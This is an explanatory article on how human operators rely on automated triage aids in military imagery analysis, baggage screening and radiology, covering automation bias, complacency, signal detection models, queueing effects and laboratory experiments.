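# Human reliance on automated triage recommendations in military and safety-critical decision aids

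## What triage aids do and how people can go wrong with them

A triage aid is a system that sorts cases so that people examine some of them first, more closely, or not at all. A case is an item that somebody has to judge, such as a satellite image, a suitcase, an X-ray, an emergency call or a possible target. Armed forces, hospitals and airports use these aids because cases arrive faster than people can look at them. The operator is the person who uses the aid and makes or approves the decision. Research on triage aids is mostly about how the operator's judgement changes when a machine has already sorted the cases.

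Suppose an imagery analyst has to find the missile launchers in 10,000 satellite images. An aid flags 300 of the images and leaves the other 9,700 unflagged. Launchers appear in 50 images, of which the aid flags 40 and misses 10. (These numbers are invented; real aids do better or worse.) Prevalence, the share of all cases that contain what she is looking for, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real finds, is 40 in 300, or about 13%. Most of the flagged images are therefore false alarms, even though the aid catches 80% of the launchers. This often happens in searches for rare things, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags when almost all the cases are empty. Here, a rate of 2.6% across 9,950 empty images produces about 260.

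*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the satellite company Maxar's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, flags objects in such data, and analysts then review and validate the labels. It is less clear how much this has changed daily work. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from reported growth, while Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that American intelligence and defence organisations still analyse imagery mostly by hand. Shelby Pierson ran analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces much of that work. Both accounts can be true, since people can have access to Maven without changing how they work.

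### Four designs

The most useful way to tell triage aids apart is to ask what becomes of the 9,700 images that the aid passed over.

A triage aid is a filter if nobody sees the cases it doesn't flag. Large American airports use one for checked luggage. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) described the system in a 2008 page titled *“Stand-Alone” Baggage Screening System Schematic*. Scanners examine bags on a conveyor, and when a bag triggers an alarm, its image goes to a room where officers decide whether to open it. TSA (2022) reports that the agency screens 1.4 million checked bags a day and physically inspects about 5% of them, or some 70,000. The scanner or an officer viewing the image clears the rest.

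The nearest military equivalent is change detection, in which software compares a new image with a baseline of the same place and marks the differences. Pierson counts it as an advantage that analysts no longer have to scan whole scenes, but this also means they skip areas that look unchanged. They can still open the full scene, though some satellite designs would remove that option. Satellogic's *Pushing Intelligence to the Edge*, the satellite company's account of its own plans, describes sorting images in orbit, where those with no activity of interest may be held for a later download or never sent to the ground.

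A ranking keeps every case but changes the order in which people see them. In US law, FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers hospital software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans only if it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". It also lists risks to patients: the software may fail to move a sick patient up, or its alerts about some patients may delay the reading of other patients' images. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a military exercise from his own experience as a US Army Reserve officer, in which an AI system watched hotel surveillance feeds for members of the opposing team. When one of them left by a side exit with his head lowered and wearing a simple disguise, the system ranked that feed below others where it had more confident matches.

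A cue marks part of a case that someone will read anyway. Maven's computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video. The FDA has a separate class for image analysers that direct a clinician's attention to parts of a mammogram, breast ultrasound, chest X-ray or dental X-ray. With these aids, the unflagged part of the image stays on the screen.

Last, a triage aid can recommend a verdict on every case, including the routine ones. In 2003, the Patriot air-defence system did this with rule-based software that classified incoming tracks as threats. Talbert counts the crews' trust in those classifications among the causes of two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. In data annotation, a civilian example with much lower stakes, an AI system suggests an answer and a person accepts or corrects it.

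These labels describe how people use the software at least as much as how it was built. The yellow box is a cue for an analyst who is already watching that feed. But during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan there were more cameras than people to watch them, and if analysts look only at feeds where a box appears, the same software acts as a filter. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity" among Maven's successes. A ranking also becomes a filter if the queue never empties, because nobody reaches the items at the bottom. How people use an aid on a busy day is therefore a better guide to which label fits than the design in its manual.

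### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose the aid flags an image of a farm and draws a box labelled "launcher" around a grain trailer. The analyst trusts the label, mistakes the trailer for a launcher and reports it. She has made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. The aid also fails to flag a real launcher under a tree line in one of the 9,700 images, so she never reports it. This is an omission error, which means missing something because the aid did not flag it.

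Complacency is different in kind, because it describes her conduct and not the result. It means checking an aid less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. If she never opens an unflagged image, though the aid misses one launcher in five and a missed launcher could cost lives, she is complacent even in a week when there was nothing to miss. (Formal models can work out how much checking is enough, and the answer is sometimes "very little", so an operator who seldom checks is not complacent by that fact alone.)

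Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an aid's correct advice. For example, an analyst who has just dismissed twenty flags in a row might also dismiss the next one, which marks a real launcher. Some studies use a looser measure and count every failure to follow the aid. That measure would be misleading here, because the analyst should reject 260 of the aid's 300 flags, and it would count those correct rejections as aversion.

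Two more terms are neutral descriptions of what an operator does. Compliance is acting when the aid flags a case. Reliance on silence is leaving a case alone because the aid did not flag it. The technical literature calls this "reliance", which is easily confused with trust in general. An operator can show much of one and little of the other. For example, an analyst who double-checks every flag and never opens an unflagged image has low compliance and total reliance on silence. A questionnaire about how much she trusts the aid would not distinguish the two.

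Verification means checking the aid's output against evidence that the aid did not supply or summarise. For example, an analyst checking a label on an image of a farm could open last week's image of the same farm or request a radar pass. Studying the cropped picture and its confidence score for longer would not verify the label, because both came from the aid. A person could therefore follow a rule to "review" the output without verifying it. CSIS writes that Maven makes validating labels quick and straightforward, which is convenient, but a quick validation may not include any verification.

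Automation bias means giving an aid's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, in place of one's own search for evidence, though authors use the term somewhat inconsistently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat omission and commission errors as its two usual forms. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, say that wrong advice triggers automation bias, whereas missing advice exposes complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their well-known review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, use the broader definition and find similar attentional processes behind automation bias and complacency. In their account, complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners.

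Omission errors and commission errors are outcomes that an investigator can count if the truth about each case is known. Automation bias and complacency are explanations for such errors, but an error alone does not prove either one, because a careful analyst with no aid could also mistake the grain trailer for a launcher. Alberdi et al. (2009) started from a case study in computer-assisted cancer detection and traced omission errors to several mechanisms that call for different defences.

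Sources differ on whether relying too much or too little on automation is the bigger worry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Pierson describes the opposite problem in imagery analysis, where she says analysts treat automation as merely advisory even when models outperform people working alone. She attributes this partly to a profession that rewards personal judgement and partly to the fact that analysts are accountable for the product. She gives no figures and is arguing for wider adoption, so her account is best read as an insider's testimony. Kahn and colleagues also present the US Navy's Aegis combat system as a case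 in which bias against the automation caused harm.

### Why a missed case is harder to catch than a wrong flag

Of the 300 images flagged for the analyst, 260 are false alarms. She can find this out in her ordinary work, because she looks at each flagged image and it usually contains the evidence against the flag. The 10 missed launchers are among the 9,700 unflagged images, about one in every 970, and her normal work doesn't involve looking at those.

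This also skews what she learns about the aid. After a month she can judge how often it raises false alarms, but she has no sound basis for judging how often it misses launchers. She might even conclude that an aid that flags so many farms is unlikely to miss launchers.

How bad a miss by the aid is depends on the aid's design. With a cue, the missed object is still in the picture the operator is reading. With a recommendation of "no launcher", she has the image and can disagree. With a ranking, she reaches the missed case eventually, so the harm is delay. With a filter, she never sees the image, so she will miss the launcher even if she is alert, sceptical and well trained.

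Talbert builds his whole argument on this. He says automation bias means weighing visible options badly, whereas a system that shows a commander one target and screens out the alternatives upstream removes the choice before anyone can weigh it. His article is an opinion piece, and he offers the hotel exercise as an illustration, not as proof, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. The usual definition of an omission error covers both an analyst who could have opened the image but didn't bother and one who had no way to open it. Only the first analyst can be complacent. The second case raises the questions of who set the threshold and whether anyone ever checks a sample of the discarded images.

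In the exercise, a later sensor cue suggested that the man had left the building, so an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven gait. This recovery required a recording and a second source of evidence that did not depend on the aid. If the images had come from a satellite that discards uninteresting ones in orbit, the analyst would have had nothing to rewind. The man had also dressed to get past a camera. When an opponent is trying to hide, the cases an aid misses are not random and may well be the ones that matter most.

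Whether a miss counts as a loss depends on what would have happened without the aid. Suppose the analyst has time for only 300 images. If she picks them at random, she finds one or two launchers, but with the aid she finds up to 40. Without the aid, she would almost certainly have missed the 10 launchers that the filter missed, much as some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went entirely unwatched. The filter is clearly worth using in that case. Its benefit is less obvious where people used to read everything, as in a radiology department, and the FDA's insistence that the normal reading process remain the default for every case makes sense there.

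Workload saving is the fall in human work against a stated baseline, measured in cases, readings, hours or staff, so any claim about saved labour depends on the baseline chosen. If the analyst would otherwise have read all 10,000 images, the aid saves her 97% of the cases. If she would have read only 300 anyway, it saves her no work, and the benefit is in what she finds. CSIS quotes an assessment that an Army corps with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people in place of more than 2,000. That staff saving compares exercises with a real war fought using technology from twenty years earlier. Verification reduces all such savings, because the analyst has to open unflagged images that the aid was supposed to spare her.

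No single kind of study can show how these benefits and risks balance. Formal models can be used to estimate how much checking is worthwhile, given assumed error rates and stakes. Laboratory experiments can show whether an aid causes people to check less or follow bad advice, because the researcher knows the right answer to every case. Many of the founding experiments used older, rule-based automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, though Bengio and colleagues report similar patterns with AI. Experiments with military tasks test whether the effects carry over to that work and to trained personnel. Timed comparisons and simulations measure the time saved. Randomised trials in working services can show whether an aid changes workload and outcomes for real patients or callers. Records of routine use can show whether the savings last after the novelty wears off, though other changes in the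 service may explain the results. Accident inquiries and wartime reports describe in detail how a failure unfolded, but they cannot show how often such failures happen, because cases where the aid was right are not investigated. Tests of remedies measure whether training, warnings or a different interface makes people check the aid's advice again.

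## Formal models of how much checking is right

Whether an operator is complacent depends on how much checking is right. Formal models can calculate this amount for an aid with known error rates. They identify the quantities that matter, but they cannot show how people behave, and misjudging the consequences of checking or not checking produces a bad answer.

An analyst reviewing the same 10,000 satellite images, 50 of which show missile launchers, might instead have an aid that flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other images. This aid would flag about 543 images, of which 45 would show launchers, so its positive predictive value would be about 8%. It would leave about 9,457 images unflagged, and 5 of those would show launchers.

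### Two judges of the same image

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how someone decides whether a thing is present when the evidence is noisy. Each image gives the analyst an impression, weak or strong, that it shows a launcher. The impression is usually stronger when a launcher is there, but a grain trailer can look like a launcher and trees can hide a real one. The analyst reports a launcher when the impression is stronger than some threshold.

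Her sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is the gap between the average impression from images with a launcher and the average from images without one, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of launchers she reports, the false-alarm rate is the share of empty images she reports by mistake, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d' of 0 means guessing, and 5 is almost perfect. The aid, with rates of 90% and 5%, has a d' of about 2.9. Suppose the analyst's is 2.5. If she sets her threshold midway between the two averages, she catches 89% of the launchers and reports 11% of the empty images.

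Moving the threshold doesn't change d'. A lower threshold catches more launchers and produces more false reports. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best one:

best threshold = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × (cost of a false report / cost of a miss)

The result is the minimum likelihood ratio for reporting a launcher, which is how many times more probable the analyst's impression must be with a launcher in the image than without one. With a prevalence of 0.5%, the first term is 199. If a miss is no worse than a false report, she should report a launcher only on very strong evidence. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the two terms roughly cancel and the midway threshold is right.

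Two judges can do better than either alone because they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a d' of 2.5 and they add their impressions. The gap between launcher images and empty images doubles to 5, but the noise grows only by a factor of √2, about 1.41, because one judge's error often offsets the other's. Their joint d' is therefore 5 / 1.41, or about 3.5. With midway thresholds, the error rate falls from 11% for one judge to 4% for the two combined. For judges of unequal sensitivity, the best joint d' is √(d'₁² + d'₂²), which requires giving more weight to the better judge's impression.

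An operator with a triage aid seldom gets the full benefit of combining two judgments, because many aids give only a yes or no, which hides the difference between a borderline case and an obvious one. For such aids, Meyer and Kuchar approximate the combined sensitivity as √(d'₁² + d'₂² − 0.3 × d'₁ × d'₂), which gives about 3.26 when the operator and the aid each have a sensitivity (d') of 2.5.

Both formulas also assume that the judges' errors are independent. If tree cover hides launchers from both the analyst and the aid, the second opinion adds less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, even the ideal joint d' is only 2.9, and with a perfect correlation it is 2.5, the same as for one judge. This is a reason to verify a label with a radar pass or an older image, whose errors are less likely to match the aid's.

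A person and an aid working together improve most on the better of the two alone when they are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person with a sensitivity (d') of 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally sensitive yes/no aid, but only 1.08 with an aid whose d' is 0.5. If the aid's d' is 2, the pair can reach at most 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to the aid's performance.

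### What a flag should change

Before the analyst sees the aid's output, the odds against a launcher in any given image are 199 to 1. They fall to 11 to 1 if the aid flags the image and rise to about 1,890 to 1 if it does not. Her threshold for reporting a launcher should shift with these odds. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false report, she should report a flagged image unless her own impression favours "no launcher" by more than 18 to 1. She should report an unflagged image only if her impression favours a launcher by more than 9 to 1.

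*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, sets out how to turn such thresholds into hits and false reports. For the launcher example, the calculation gives these averages:

| How the analyst works | Images she reads | Launchers she reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 10,000 | 45 | 1,050 |
| With the aid, reading everything | 10,000 | 48 | 380 |
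| With the aid, reading only flagged images | 543 | 45 | 230 |

An analyst who reads only the flagged images finds as many launchers as she would by reading all 10,000 without the aid, and makes about a fifth as many false reports. She never sees five of the launchers because their images aren't flagged, but without the aid she would have failed to recognise about five. If she also read the other 9,457 images, she would find roughly three more.

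These figures apply when her errors are independent of the aid's and she sets both thresholds perfectly. Meyer and Kuchar also worked out what happens when she sets the thresholds imperfectly. They define trust as how far she moves her threshold in response to the aid, compared with how far she should move it. With far too much trust, the pair performs like the aid alone, and with far too little it performs like the person alone. Trusting a weak aid too much therefore leaves her worse off than she would be without it, while trusting a very good aid too little makes the pair perform worse than the aid alone.

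*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared real decisions with these ideals. Across three experiments, 113 people at Flinders University in Australia judged whether a speckled image contained more blue or more orange. A simulated aid gave its answer first, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time.

The aid raised participants' d' by 0.54 on average but left it about 1.0 below the ideal. Their accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%, so most would have done better by accepting every answer from the aid. Their thresholds moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, but participants seem to have ignored it.

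*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) report similar shortfalls. These look like the opposite of automation bias, but Bartlett and McCarley's participants always had the image in front of them and learned after each answer whether it was correct. The experiments tested how people weigh advice about something they are already looking at, so they could not test whether people would take the time to open an image that the aid had passed over.

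### What checking costs in time

The time an aid saves depends on how much checking people still do:

total time = flagged cases × time to verify each + share of unflagged cases checked × unflagged cases × time for each

The reading times below are invented, and real ones have to come from timed studies.

| How the analyst works | Hours | Launchers in the images she opens |
|---|---|---|
| No aid, every image at 30 seconds | 83 | 50 |
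| Flagged images only, at 60 seconds | 9 | 45 |
| Flagged images, plus a random 10% of the rest at 30 seconds | 17 | 45.5 on average |
| Flagged images, plus all the rest at 20 seconds | 62 | 50 |
| Flagged images, plus all the rest at 30 seconds | 88 | 50 |

Checking every image at the normal speed takes longer than working without the aid, because the analyst opens all 10,000 images and spends twice as long on the 543 flagged ones. She saves more than 20 hours if she spends 20 seconds on each unflagged image, but only because she reads those images faster. If reading faster makes her less sensitive, some of that saving comes from careless reading. The trade may still be sensible because launchers are so rare among the unflagged images, but a study that reported only the hours saved would not show the loss of sensitivity.

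The time saved also depends on how long each flag takes to verify. If each took a little over nine minutes, perhaps because the analyst had to find and compare older images, checking the flagged images alone would take the original 83 hours. More than nine-tenths of that time would go on false alarms. An aid that missed just as many launchers but raised fewer false alarms would therefore save more work.

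### What a random audit can find

Opening a random 10% of the unflagged images adds 946 images and about 8 hours of work. Each missed launcher has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The sample contains 0.5 missed launchers on average, so the analyst comes across one for every 16 hours of checking, compared with one launcher every 12 minutes among the flagged images.

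She also has to recognise a launcher when she sees one. With the strict threshold that suits unflagged images, she would recognise only about 64% of launchers, which raises the chance that the audit finds none to 72%.

A clean audit is weak evidence that the aid misses few launchers. If the unflagged images contained 28 launchers, a 10% sample would still include none of them about 5% of the time, so a clean sample cannot rule out 28 misses at the usual 95% confidence. The aid found 45 launchers, so the analyst could not tell from this audit whether it missed 10% of all launchers or almost 40%.

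If the aim is to find more launchers, the extra 8 hours are better spent checking more flags. Suppose the aid's owner lowers its threshold until it wrongly flags 10% of empty images. With the same d', it would catch 95% of the launchers. Checking all its flags would take about 17 hours, the same as checking the original flags and doing the audit, but the analyst would see two or three additional launchers on average, compared with half a launcher from the audit.

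Audits are better for measuring the aid's performance, especially when their results are combined. Over ten batches like this one, the aid would miss about 50 launchers, and the chance that ten 10% samples contained none of them is 0.5%. Ten clean samples in a row would indicate that the aid misses at most about three launchers per batch. This works only if the aid, the terrain and the enemy's methods of concealment stay roughly the same. If the enemy found a way to hide from the aid in the tenth batch, the combined results would barely change.

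### When it is right to check rarely

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". If an aid is very reliable, an operator with other work to do may be right to check it only rarely. She will then sometimes be looking elsewhere when the aid fails, so a missed failure does not prove that she checked too little. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out the optimal rate of checking and then show that the operator checked less often than that.

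*Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's view that behaviour called complacent "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They thought the word "complacency" blamed the operator for failing to detect a signal.

The launcher example supports them. The analyst needs about 25 hours to find each launcher among the unflagged images, allowing for those she sees but doesn't recognise. If she has nothing more urgent to do and a missed launcher could sink a ship, the search is worth 25 hours. But if more batches of 10,000 images are waiting, she could use those hours to verify all the flags in nearly three of them, and the flagged images would include more than 100 launchers. She would then be right to leave every unflagged image unopened, though doing so could be complacent if she had no backlog.

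This defence has a limit, since an analyst who never opens an unflagged image will not notice if the aid starts to miss 40% of launchers, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage. Some checking is worthwhile just to keep the estimate of the miss rate up to date, even if it finds few launchers. The analyst may not need to do this checking herself, because a separate audit team could do it for everyone who uses the aid.

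To compare an operator's checking fairly with the optimal amount, an investigator has to know how often the aid misses and how much of that the operator could have known at the time. The investigator also has to know how long each check takes, how likely it is to expose a miss, how much harm a miss would do, and the value of the work the operator would have put aside. The outcome alone does not show how much the operator checked, so the investigator also needs a record of what she opened or looked at. Researchers can fix or record most of this in a laboratory, and some experiments have compared people's checking with such a standard. After an accident, investigators usually have to guess much of it.

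*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model of optimal monitoring for a flight simulation in which people did several tasks and automation handled one of them. The model measures how efficiently participants divided their attention. In earlier experimental data, people with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model's optimum. The researchers concluded that complacency did not explain this poor performance, because participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas a complacent operator's monitoring should get worse as her trust grows.

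In that model, the best pattern of checking was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. This is hard to reconcile with the launcher example, where a lower miss rate makes each check less worthwhile. The disagreement shows that whether operators are judged complacent can depend heavily on which costs the modeller includes.

### What a ranking does to the queue

A ranking mainly changes how long each case waits. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA used queueing theory to estimate those waits when hospital software moves flagged scans ahead of the rest.

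One of their examples is a clinic with a single radiologist, who takes ten minutes on average to read a scan and has enough work to fill 80% of the time. One patient in ten has the disease. The aid flags 95% of these patients and wrongly flags 12% of the others. When a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist stops reading whatever scan is on the screen, reads the flagged one, and then returns to the interrupted scan.

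Without the aid, the average wait is 40 minutes. With it, the model's formulas give an average of about 2 minutes for flagged scans and 50 minutes for unflagged ones. Patients with the disease wait about 36 minutes less on average, and healthy patients wait about 4 minutes longer. But the 5% of sick patients whom the aid misses go to the back of the queue with the healthy ones and wait about 10 minutes longer than they would without it.

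Averaged over everybody, the wait is still 40 minutes. This follows from what queueing theorists call a conservation law. As long as the radiologist never sits idle while scans are waiting, and flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read, a new order can only shift waiting time from some patients to others. (An aid that picked out the quickest scans and put those first would shorten the average wait, as Thompson and colleagues point out, but the radiologist would still have the same amount to read.)

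The aid helps most in a busy clinic with few staff. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, patients wait about 4 minutes without the aid, so it can save little time. At 95%, the average wait without the aid is 190 minutes. With it, flagged scans would wait only about 2 minutes, but unflagged ones would wait almost 240. In an overloaded department, flagged patients can therefore be seen quickly while sick patients whom the aid missed face long delays.

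The result also depends on how radiologists respond to a flag. If the radiologist in the busy clinic finished the current scan before turning to the flagged one, the time saved for sick patients would fall from 36 minutes to about 29. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) applies the same approach to scans for blood clots in the lungs, where earlier studies had disagreed about whether triage saved time. The time saved varied with how radiologists worked and roughly matched the model's predictions, so differences in workflow might explain some of the conflicting results.

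Many departments now have more than one aid. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the model to several aids that reorder the same queue, including an example with four aids and nine diseases. Some groups of patients wait less and others wait longer, so a trial that measures waits only for the disease its own aid is designed to detect could miss a delay to patients with another urgent condition.

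Suppose the imagery analyst used her aid to rank the images, opening the 543 flagged ones first and then all the others, at 30 seconds each. The whole job would still take 83 hours, but she would reach the 45 flagged launchers within the first four and a half hours, compared with an average of 42 hours in random order. She would reach the five launchers the aid missed after an average of 44 hours, two hours later than in random order. The ranking is well worth that delay if she reads to the end.

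HealthExec, a trade publication, reports a similar view from Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who wrote that triage leaves radiologists' workload "unchanged". He also pointed out that radiologists can infer the AI's conclusion from a scan's place in the queue before they look at the image. According to signal detection theory, knowing this should somewhat lower their threshold for calling a flagged scan abnormal. Jha worries that radiologists will see abnormalities that aren't there, or hedge in their reports.

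Hedging could also slow them down. Thompson and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because it uses the same reading time for each scan with and without the aid. If flagged scans in the busy clinic took 12 minutes to read instead of 10, the average wait for all patients would rise from 40 minutes to about 54.

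## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance and missed checks

Laboratory researchers can tell whether someone checked too little, because they decide in advance when the aid will fail and can record what the person looked at. They can also give the same cases to people without an aid.

### The founding flight simulation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, with matching error rates.

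Eighty undergraduates each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, which needed constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so someone busy with the joystick could miss the event.

Half the students had a simple 1990s automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers designed it to miss 6 of the 100 events and, on 6 others, to recommend something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the instruments were always right, so they could check any message with a glance.

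| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong recommendations, and 23% followed every one.

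In the totals in the NASA report, people with the aid did better than those without it by five events in 100. They gained about 11 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was silent or wrong. In the abstract of the 1999 paper, Skitka and colleagues write that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which events were gained and lost. It would not be if the six included an engine fire and the eleven were routine position reports.

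Moray and Inagaki's defence of people who seldom check, that they may have something better to do, doesn't fit these students very well. Those with the aid were no better at following the circle than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult. They didn't think the aid was infallible either. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so their own estimate gave them more reason to watch the gauges than the true rate did.

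Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Those who reported a greater number of wrong recommendations made fewer errors, though this might only mean that the students who checked were the ones who noticed the aid's failures.

Pilots did something similar in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system displayed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine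 running.

Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations, including "cognitive laziness", meaning that people like short cuts and the computer is usually right. This is plausible, but her experiment couldn't test it properly because the gauges were on the screen the whole time. Nobody could tell whether a student had never looked at them or had looked and taken nothing in.

### Counting the checks

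Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured how much people check an automated aid by comparing the readings each person consulted with the readings needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis. The aid diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) uses essentially the same task and describes it in detail.

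When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an alarm lights up and the aid displays a diagnosis. The operator has to send the right repair order. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so every check leaves a record. Each then appears for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which checks were needed to verify each diagnosis. A simple fault needed two readings, a moderately complex one needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings plus two test interventions in the system. Each operator's score was the share of these checks they made before sending the first repair order.

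This standard is stricter than asking whether the operator did some checking, but less complete than the formal models' standard of optimal checking, because it leaves out the value of the operator's other work.

Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in the 2008 experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. In a companion experiment with 24 participants, described by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 75% did. Most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not completed the necessary checks. People checked more if the aid had failed during their training than if the trainers had only mentioned that it might.

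The laziness explanation predicts the results so far, but the 2012 experiment complicated it. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students for a whole session and brought them back on another day. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of the aid. All three gave a diagnosis but differed in how much of the repair they automated. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis.

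While the aid was working properly, participants made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, and this share didn't fall over two hours of work. They did gradually stop looking at extra readings that were relevant but not needed, which seems more like a sensible way to save effort than complacency.

The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Only one of the 14 who worked without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so people with this training could identify it from the available evidence.

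Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to recognize the error. The other 7 sent the repair order before they finished checking.

The records also show that during normal operation, the 11 students who would later miss the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as the others did. When the wrong diagnosis came, the students who caught it spent longer on each reading, while the 11 carried on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing".

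For most of these students, inattention is a better explanation than laziness, because they clicked through the checks but got no benefit from doing so. After 18 confirmations in a row, they probably expected a nineteenth and read the numbers as a formality. But the clicks show only that the readings were on the screen. Students who noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway would leave much the same record, though they might hesitate. After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can follow wrong advice because they don't finish checking, discount what they find, or don't process it.

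A supervisor who relied on these activity logs to check that operators had verified the aid's output would have passed 11 of the 18 people who made the mistake.

Students in this experiment still made fewer errors with the aid than without it. Before the aid failed, students who used it diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% for unaided students in the same period. Over all 19 faults, aided students averaged roughly half a wrong diagnosis each, and unaided students averaged nearly two. As in Skitka's simulator, the aid prevented many ordinary errors but introduced a few that unaided people rarely made.

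### Searching images for something rare

Reading mammograms is closer to an imagery analyst's work than tasks with gauges and valves are, because readers search a picture for something that usually isn't there. Computer-aided detection (CAD), a type of software older than today's AI, marks suspicious parts of a mammogram, so it is a cue in the sense used earlier.

In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed a British study in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without a computer's marks for possible cancers. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But Alberdi's team found an effect that the average had hidden, which was that correct marks tended to help readers and incorrect ones tended to mislead them.

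The study contained too few cancers that the software had missed, so the team ran another experiment. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 of the same readers 60 new cases. Thirty had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of these, either by leaving the mammogram unmarked or by marking the wrong place. In the earlier sets, it had missed only about three in ten cancers. The team kept the new set similar in other ways so that the readers wouldn't notice how much worse the software performed on it.

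Readers using software that marked possible cancers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, which surprised the researchers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks. This group caught significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The aided group included 12 radiologists and the unaided group 6. Having more radiologists should, if anything, have helped the aided group, so this difference is unlikely to explain its poorer results.

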